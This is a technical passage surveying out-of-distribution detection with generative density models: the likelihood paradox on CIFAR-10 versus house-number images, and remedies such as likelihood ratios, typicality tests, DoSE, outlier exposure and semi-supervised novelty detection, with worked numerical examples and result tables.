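A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means a typical house-number image had a density about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with Glow in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found an AUROC of 6.4%, far worse than guessing.

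This result is known as the likelihood paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. But the effect did not occur in reverse. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

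The paradox remained in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. The volume term had at first seemed to be the cause because it was much larger for house numbers.

### What could explain the paradox

Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation for the constant-volume model to show that lower variance should lead to a higher average log density, whatever the network's weights. As predicted, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

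A normal distribution shows how this can happen without any estimation error. Suppose each ID input consists of d independent standard normal values. Its squared distance from the centre has mean d and variance 2d, so nearly all inputs lie close to radius √d. For d = 3,072, their distance from the centre averages about 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The log density is highest at the centre, where it is 1,536 higher than at that radius, but the region near the centre has so little volume that inputs practically never fall there.

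Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the typical set explains the paradox. The typical set contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average for the distribution. On this view, images of house numbers lie outside the typical set because their density is too high.

If the outliers are also normal and centred on the same point, but with half the standard deviation, a detector that flags low values of the exact p_in has an AUROC of 29.5% for d = 1, 20% for d = 2 and 2.0% for d = 10. A better density estimate can't fix this, because the detector already uses the exact p_in. The exact density ratio ranks the same points in the opposite order, so its AUROC for d = 10 is 98.0%.

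Other explanations focus on how predictable images are. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the background can dominate an image's likelihood. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. A flow can therefore assign a high density to an image with large, smooth areas, whatever the image shows.

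Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that makes the role of predictability precise. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the outlier distribution and M the model. The average log density that M gives ID data, minus the average it gives outliers, is

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy, the average of a distribution's own negative log density. Predictable images have low entropy. If the outliers' entropy is low enough, the whole expression is negative and the paradox appears. In the normal example with a perfect model, the expression equals −0.375d, so the problem grows with the number of dimensions.

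### Is the true density or the model at fault?

Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error. They think it is reasonable to assume that a house number would never appear among CIFAR-10 images, even in an unlimited sample. If so, the true p_in is zero for every house number, and a perfect model would detect them all. For that model, the KL(Q‖M) term in the identity would be infinite, so low entropy could not cause a paradox.

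A tiny error could make a density model rank outliers as more familiar than in-distribution (ID) images. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the ID images to the outliers, spread evenly, each outlier gets a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each ID image slightly less. The model then ranks every outlier as more familiar than any ID image, although its average log-likelihood on ID data falls only from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 possible outliers, moving just 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking. Testing the model on held-out ID data would hardly reveal such errors, and the model would rarely generate an outlier.

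Zhang and colleagues also argue that the boundary of the typical set is arbitrary. In long sequences of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the all-heads sequence is outside the typical set, even though it is the most likely single sequence. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability.

Several findings suggest that the model is a cause of the high likelihoods some outliers receive. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, Glow gave CIFAR images almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, but PixelCNN and the autoencoder separated them better. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, another family of density models, give these outliers lower likelihoods, although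 their densities there can be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN to lower the density of particular outliers and found that ID likelihoods could stay high, so the densities of these outliers are largely not determined by ID data.

This evidence favours estimation error as the explanation for house numbers but does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the two true distributions overlap. If the distributions overlap, even a perfect model can produce the paradox, as in the normal example.

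### Remedies and the outliers they assume

Ren and colleagues compare the model with a second one, the background model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the second model learns from noisy copies of the ID data, on the assumption that noise damages the foreground more than the background. If both models give the background the same density, it cancels in

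log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the background model's density, and a low result suggests an outlier. This amounts to using p₀ as p_out, so the score is the best possible one only if outliers are distributed like the noisy copies.

Ren and colleagues report large improvements on images and genetic sequences. But when Morningstar and colleagues applied the method to Glow, the AUROC for house numbers stayed at 6.4%. They suggest the method may work better with models that predict one pixel at a time, such as PixelCNN.

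Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for image complexity instead. If an image compresses to c(x) bits, the outlier score is

−log₂ p(x) − c(x).

A file of c bits corresponds to a probability of about 2^(−c), so this too is a density ratio, with the compression program taking the place of p_out. It suits outliers that compress well. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the correction raised the AUROC of a FashionMNIST autoencoder from 16.5% to 93.2% on handwritten digits, but lowered it from 100% to 49.0% on random noise, which compresses badly.

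The typicality test flags inputs whose log-likelihood is far above or below the training average. Nalisnick and colleagues designed it for batches of images from a single source. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, it rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. The test fails when outliers have typical likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave images of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letters.

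Morningstar and colleagues addressed this weakness with density of states estimation (DoSE), which uses several summary statistics. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the normal log density of z and the volume term. If the two parts are typically −10 and 4 for ID images, and −14 and 8 for outliers, the total is −6 in both cases. The typicality test then can't separate the outliers from the ID images, but a test on either part can.

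DoSE works as follows:

1. Compute the statistics for the ID training images.
2. Fit a one-dimensional kernel estimate to each statistic.
3. Add up the log densities of a new image's statistics and flag the image if the total is low.

With CelebA as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, this raised AUROC from 63.4% for typicality to 86.1%. Fitting a model to all the statistics jointly raised it to 94.9%. But DoSE reached only 56.9% in separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

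DoSE reduces 3,072 dimensions to three statistics, so its density estimates need far fewer samples. It doesn't specify p_out, but it in effect assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the values of those statistics, much as scoring by p_in alone assumes that they are spread evenly over the inputs.

### Adding noise to change the entropy

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to images of house numbers but not to the ID images. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, AUROC rose from far below 50% to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels. Such weak noise hardly changes what a picture shows, so this is good evidence that entropy strongly affects the model's likelihood. It does not show whether the true density would behave the same way.

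A deployed detector can't add noise only to outliers, because it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon therefore add noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to every image. Here λ is the image's greatest similarity to any ID training image, measured with the features of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and α is a constant. With α = 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.2 for one with a similarity of 0.5.

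They tested this method, called SPEM, on ten pairs of data sets with ResFlow, another normalizing flow. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, AUROC rose from 2.6% to 99.2%. But λ alone reached 99.5% and matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. When the flow was given only the noise, AUROC was 99.4%. The pretrained features therefore account for most of SPEM's success.

Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone on these images. To test whether SPEM could help when similarity is less reliable, they replaced λ with random values that had an AUROC of about 76%. With house numbers as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, SPEM reached an AUROC of 81.6%. But the flow's unmodified likelihood reached 99.7% on this pair, so the added noise made detection much worse.

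### Why the paradox is rare in tables

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench. They trained it on half of the normal data and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. Its average AUROC was 85.8%, the highest of the 14 methods compared; the next best had 83.6%. They chose each method's settings by average AUROC on these same data sets, so the figures depend on some access to anomalies.

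The flow's AUROC fell below 50% on only one data set, yeast, where eight of the other 13 methods also did worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues do not count this as a paradox. Under their definition, most other methods must beat the flow, and every method that beats it must do so by more than a threshold. A single method with a tiny lead can therefore rule out a paradox, so the number of AUROC values below 50% is easier to interpret.

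They attribute the difference between tables and images partly to the tables' lower dimension. To test this, they reduced images to between 30 and 1,024 components. With CelebA as the ID data and house numbers as the outliers, AUROC rose from 12.1% with 1,024 components to 47.1% with 30. AUROC also rose for the other two pairs in which the outliers had lower entropy, but it stayed below 50% for all three, so the paradox remained.

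Their other explanation is that features in tables are less strongly correlated than pixels. They estimated each data set's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. For four image collections it was at most 2% of the number of pixel values, while for many tables it was a much larger share of the number of features. But the 512 features that a pretrained network computed from CIFAR-10 images had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, or 4.5%, and the flow showed no paradox on them either, so weak correlation does not seem necessary for avoiding the paradox.

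### Testing the noise instead of the likelihood

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous flow without computing a likelihood. The flow gradually turns an image into noise by following directions that a network has learned. If the image is ID and the flow is accurate, its 3,072 noise values should look like independent samples from one normal distribution. A single image therefore supplies enough values for a statistical test.

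The method, called SITN, makes two checks. The first uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to measure how far the distribution of the values is from normal. The second tests for repeating patterns by dividing the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is about 1 for uncorrelated noise and higher if there are patterns. SITN converts both results to percentiles among held-out ID images and uses the higher one as the score. For example, an image at the 60th percentile on one check and the 99th on the other has a score of 0.99.

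The table compares results from three studies that used CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Each cell gives AUROC for house numbers, then for CelebA faces.

| Score | Glow (Morningstar and colleagues) | ResFlow (Kim and Yoon) | Continuous flow (Bomatter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.4% / 91.4% | 2.6% / 63.5% | 10.5% / 49.6% |
| Complexity correction | – | 79.4% / 62.5% | 78.2% / 61.5% |
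| Typicality | 87.0% / 84.8% | 88.7% / 36.3% | 79.0% / 42.1% |
| DoSE | 97.3% / 97.6% | – | 80.2% / 43.2% |
| SITN | – | – | 94.6% / 67.1% |

Raw likelihood fails on house numbers with all three flows, and typicality improves the results with all three. DoSE's near-perfect results do not carry over to the continuous flow, where it does worse than guessing on faces. The complexity correction is also unreliable. With CelebA as the ID data and house numbers as the outliers, its AUROC was 80.0% in Kim and Yoon's test but 7.7% in Bomatter and colleagues'.

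SITN has the best results on the continuous flow. Calibrating it on ID images controls its false alarm rate but not the share of outliers it catches. It also tends to flag ID images with large plain backgrounds, which the flow fails to turn into normal noise.

Image preparation may explain some of the differences between studies. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA faces to the size of CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images makes them blurry and easy to tell apart from the faces. They cite an experiment by Heng and colleagues in which another detector's AUROC on this pair of datasets was 99.9% with enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 50.2% with shrunken faces.

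## Using other samples in place of the unknown outliers

A developer who has no samples of the future outliers can usually use photographs from the web, computer-generated images or random noise instead. A deployed system also collects unlabelled inputs that may include real outliers. Each source has its own density, and a detector built from it works well only to the extent that this density leads to the same ranking of inputs as the true p_out.

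### A classifier that learns the density ratio

Let p_sub be the density of the substitute outliers. Like Steinwart and colleagues with their artificial anomalies, a developer can train a classifier to separate substitutes from ID data. Let q be the classifier's probability that an input x is ID, and let the training data contain λ substitutes for every ID sample. The expected log loss at x is then proportional to

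−p_in(x) log q − λp_sub(x) log(1 − q).

The slope is zero when p_in/q equals λp_sub/(1 − q), so the best output is

q(x) = 1 / (1 + λp_sub(x)/p_in(x)).

The value of q falls steadily as the density ratio rises, so ranking inputs by q is the same as ranking them by the ratio for the substitute set, for any λ. Antipov and colleagues list classification among the traditional ways to estimate a density ratio.

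In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) use this result to compare detectors that look unrelated. Scoring inputs by p_in alone ranks them the same way as a perfect classifier trained against uniform noise. They see little reason to expect a classifier that separates photographs from noise to help detect photographs of other classes. The equivalence holds only for perfectly trained models, and they warn that real ones may approach that limit extremely slowly.

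### Outlier exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) keeps the original classifier and trains it to give uncertain predictions on substitute outliers. The loss for ID images is the usual one. The loss for a substitute is the average over all classes of −log(class probability), which is lowest when every class has the same probability. If the cat-and-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 98% for a substitute photograph of fabric, the loss is 1.97, compared with 0.69 if it gives each class 50%. The method multiplies this second loss by a constant, 0.5 for images, and adds it to the first. The detector then uses the highest softmax probability as its score.

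The table gives average AUROC before and after this extra training. The test outliers come from other collections than the substitutes.

| ID data | Substitute outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
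| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

(The paper also reports an FPR95, but it counts false alarms on ID data when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so those figures are not comparable with the ones in earlier sections.)

Substitutes can help even when they look nothing like the test outliers. A house-number classifier whose only substitutes were natural images improved from 96.4% to 99.8% at detecting icons such as emojis. Exposure to substitutes also reduces the likelihood paradox. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN on CIFAR-10, then trained it further to give substitutes a lower likelihood than ID images. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers as outliers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

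Outlier exposure does not rank inputs purely by the density ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with K classes, a perfectly trained network's highest softmax probability is

q(x)(m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K,

where m(x) is the probability of the most likely class if the input is ID. Suppose one photograph has a 90% chance of being ID but is hard to classify, with m = 0.6. Another has a 30% chance of being ID but looks very like a cat, with m = 0.98. With two classes, the scores are 0.59 and 0.64, so the detector treats the second photograph as more familiar. This is a mistake if future outliers follow p_sub. If they don't, q is less reliable, and the classifier's confidence provides some protection.

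### Good substitutes and bad ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several detectors on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as the substitute set. The table gives FPR95 for ordinary softmax confidence, for a classifier that separates ID data from substitutes, and for outlier exposure. The second detector shares its features with a network that also learns the CIFAR-10 classes.

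| Test outliers | Softmax confidence | ID-or-substitute classifier | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 63.71% | 0.04% | 3.46% |
| House numbers | 47.87% | 4.65% | 9.58% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.00% | 0.87% | 0.45% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44% | 53.93% | 42.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 77.50% | 54.05% |

The ID-or-substitute classifier is almost perfect on new images from OpenImages, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than a network that has never seen an outlier. This may be because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a detector that had partly learned to recognise the style of that source would accept images from all three datasets. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the substitute set, the same kind of classifier had an FPR95 of only 24.70% on CIFAR-100. That also suggests caution about the CIFAR results for outlier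 exposure, even though Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the substitutes. Its creators have since withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images because it contained offensive images.

If the two sets of images have been resized by different methods, a classifier can also learn to separate them by the traces of resizing. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that it can reach 100% training accuracy this way and learn nothing that helps it detect other outliers.

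A narrow substitute set has a similar effect. With house numbers as the substitutes, the classifier's FPR95 was 0% on house numbers but averaged 72.95% on seven other sets. Softmax confidence from an ordinary network averaged about 66% on those seven. (The ordinary network's row seems to list its results under the wrong outlier sets; 66% is the average after rematching them.) Multiplying the classifier's output by the highest class probability lowered the classifier's average from 72.95% to 46.27%, so class confidence can help a lot when the substitutes are poor.

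The variety of the substitute outliers seems to matter more than their quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to ten classes from CIFAR-100, its AUPR, a score that gives more weight to performance when outliers are rare, was 78.5%. It was 85.1% with thirty classes and 85.3% with fifty. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images made almost no difference. ID images with added noise did not work as substitutes, because the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else.

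Training on substitutes can also change a network's features, which matters for Li and colleagues' objection that learning the ID classes may not teach a network what sets outliers apart. In the OpenImages experiment, the substitutes affected the CIFAR-10 class predictions only through the network's shared features. The softmax confidence of those predictions still had an average FPR95 of 29.34%, compared with 53.01% for an ordinary network. The new features helped little on CIFAR-100, the outlier set closest to the ID data, where the improvement was less than two points.

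Developers can also generate synthetic outliers, commonly by training an image generator on ID data and steering it towards images near the edge of the ID distribution. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, one such method raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same network on real photographs raised it to 97.2%. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that because these generators learn only from ID data, some of their "outliers" still show ID classes, such as a recognisable horse. Detection gets worse as the training set contains more of these images. The paper's method feeds the generator random numbers from two separate regions and trains the network to tell the resulting images apart. It also aligns the features of one group with those of real ID data, so that the other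 group can serve as outliers. Compared with an earlier generator-based method, it lowered average FPR95 by 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.7 on ImageNet.

### Outliers used for tuning

Many detectors that need no outliers when they run still need some to choose their settings. The networks in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet comparison were trained without auxiliary outliers, but Sun and colleagues chose the cap by its FPR95 on images of Gaussian noise. In later papers on shaping functions, researchers chose settings the same way.

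| Detector on ImageNet | What the tuning sets | Tuning outliers | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping | One percentile | Gaussian noise | 7 |
| VRA | Two percentiles | Gaussian noise | 20 |
| VRA+ | Two percentiles and a constant | Gaussian noise | 120 |
| PLF under OpenOOD's rules | Seven parameters | 1,763 OpenImage-O photographs | 100 |

The numbers of settings for VRA and VRA+ count all the combinations of the values that Xu and colleagues list.

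For capping, the noise images supply very little information about the test outliers. The 90th percentile, chosen using the noise, gives a cap of 1.00, which was also the best cap on the real outliers. The 85th and 95th percentiles raised FPR95 by less than four points, and even the 80th and 99th kept it below 45%, well under the figure without a cap. A developer who guessed any of these values would have gained most of the benefit. Sun and colleagues also checked that noise produces the same kind of skewed activations as natural outliers, which helps to explain why choosing the cap with noise worked.

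PLF's OpenOOD results involve more outlier information, because OpenImage-O is also one of the test collections. It counts for a third of the far-outlier average on ImageNet and a fifth of the overall average.

### When the tuning and test outliers differ

An early warning came from Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They trained each detector on ID data and one set of outliers, then tested it on new ID data and a different set of outliers. They ran 308 combinations of these three data sets for each detector, using image collections and random noise.

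A network trained directly to separate the first two data sets did so almost perfectly. On the third, its accuracy averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. In general, detectors with more freedom to fit the first outliers did best in ordinary tests and lost the most accuracy in this one. This test is stricter than AUROC because the detector also has to choose its threshold using the first outliers, so part of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad ranking. The networks and methods are old, but the same problem appears in newer work.

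Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF on photographs of new classes, then also tested it on changed pictures of known classes. PLF can leave every activation unchanged, so the tuning could have returned the plain energy score. The tuned function beat that score by an average of 5.0 points of AUROC on outliers from new classes, but by only 2.2 points on changed pictures, where it did worse than the energy score on four of the eight kinds of change. Two similar cases described earlier are the activations that Li and colleagues selected to expose one set of outliers, and PLF's below-chance score on radio signals from a different day.

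### Subtracting the ID data from deployment data

Inputs that a system receives in use may contain the very outliers that matter. Let π be the share of outliers among them. Their density is then

f(x) = (1 − π)p_in(x) + πp_out(x),

which is also how Bitterwolf and colleagues describe deployment data. A developer can estimate f from unlabelled inputs and p_in from ID samples. If π is known, subtraction gives the missing density:

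p_out(x) = (f(x) − (1 − π)p_in(x)) / π.

Ranking the inputs doesn't require π. Dividing f by p_in gives 1 − π + πr(x), where r is the density ratio, and this rises with r. Given enough data, a classifier trained to separate ID samples from unlabelled deployment inputs therefore learns the best possible ranking for the outliers in that mixture. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) developed this approach in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. The developer can set the threshold on ID data to limit false alarms, as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

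Recovering either p_out itself or the probability that a particular input is an outlier does require π, and the data alone do not determine π. If π = 10% in the three-bin table, 14% of deployment inputs fall in the low bin, 61% in the middle bin and 25% in the high bin. Each row below reproduces those percentages exactly.

| Assumed share of outliers | Outliers in low bin | In middle bin | In high bin |
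|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 100% | 14% | 61% | 25% |

The reason is that some outliers may be distributed exactly like ID data, and no amount of unlabelled data can show how many there are. Any share above the true one also fits, because the developer can relabel some ID data as outliers. Shares below 6.7% do not fit, since the subtraction would leave a negative number of outliers in the low bin. The smallest share that fits is

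π₀ = π(1 − lowest density ratio),

which here is 10% × (1 − 1/3).

Blanchard and colleagues make π identifiable by assuming that p_out is not a mixture containing some p_in. The lowest ratio is then zero and π₀ equals π. This assumption is plausible if some region contains ID data but practically no outliers. It fails in the table, where even the low bin's fraction of all outliers is a third of its fraction of all ID data. *Estimation of a Two-Component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (Patra and Sen, 2016) estimates the smallest outlier share that fits the data and gives a lower confidence limit for it, without assuming a shape for p_out. A useful upper limit would need a further assumption, because a share of 100% always fits.

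### The local false discovery rate

Statisticians met the same mixture when they began to run thousands of tests at once, for example one for each gene in an experiment. Most genes show no real effect, and their test results follow a known distribution that corresponds to p_in. Bradley Efron's local false discovery rate is the probability that a result of a given size comes from one of these genes. In the notation used here, it is

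(1 − π)p_in(x) / f(x),

or the probability that an input at x is ID. In the high bin with π = 10%, it is 0.9 × 20/25, or 72%. So flagging an input there would be a false alarm nearly three times in four, although the density ratio is 3.5.

If π is unknown, replacing 1 − π with 1 gives an upper limit on the rate, which is 80% in this bin. The limit is close to the true value when outliers are rare. A detector that uses this limit doesn't need π, but it flags fewer inputs and so misses some outliers.

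### How many outliers a histogram can reveal

Sampling noise makes subtraction hard where ID data are common. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 2% of them outliers, and a developer sorts the inputs into bins. The table compares two of the bins.

| | Common bin | Rare bin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ID data | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of outliers | 10% | 10% |
| Expected ID inputs | 980 | 9.8 |
| Expected outliers | 20 | 20 |
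| Standard deviation of the total | 30 | 5.5 |
| Local false discovery rate | 98% | 33% |

Both bins should contain 20 outliers. In the common bin, the total of about 1,000 varies by 30 from one sample of inputs to the next, so subtracting 980 could easily leave −10 or 50. In the rare bin, the developer would expect about 10 inputs if there were no outliers and finds about 30. Without outliers, a count of 30 or more would occur by chance roughly once in four million samples.

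Missing the outliers in the common bin greatly affects any estimate of p_out, but has little effect on which inputs a detector should flag, because 98% of the alarms there would be false. Even if the developer knew p_in exactly, the system would need about 200,000 inputs for the expected excess in that bin to reach three standard deviations. Estimating p_in from 10,000 ID samples raises the uncertainty in the original count of 20 from 30 to about 42.

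More data cannot correct for a change in the ID data. If a new camera raised the share of ID photographs in the common bin from 10% to 10.2%, the bin would gain about 20 inputs, as many as the outliers it contains. Subtraction would count these inputs as outliers too. The method therefore needs ID samples collected under the same conditions as the deployment data.

### Detectors trained on unlabelled mixtures

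A classifier can replace the histograms, but with π = 2%, 98% of the inputs in its "outlier" training set are really ID. In the rare bin, f is 2.98 times p_in, so with training sets of equal size, the best output for the probability of the ID set is 25%, compared with 1% for a clean sample of outliers. The classifier can still rank inputs correctly in principle, but the smaller differences between outputs make the ranking harder to learn from a limited sample.

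Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, train a network to reject as many inputs as possible from an unlabelled mixture of ID data and outliers, while limiting both its classification errors and the share of known ID samples it rejects. These limits stop it from rejecting everything in the mixture. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first pick out likely outliers from the mixture by looking for inputs whose effect on the network's training differs from that of ID data. They then train a classifier on those candidates and the labelled ID samples.

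Whichever method a developer uses, the detector learns the ratio for the outliers in the mixture it was trained on. If the source changes, the old outliers become a substitute set, with the same risks as the house numbers. Retraining on recent inputs helps once there are enough new outliers to detect. Suppose a new source supplies 20 of the 10,000 inputs, a tenth of the outliers in the example, and two of them fall in another rare bin that normally holds 10 ID inputs. That increase is smaller than the bin's usual random variation of about three inputs.
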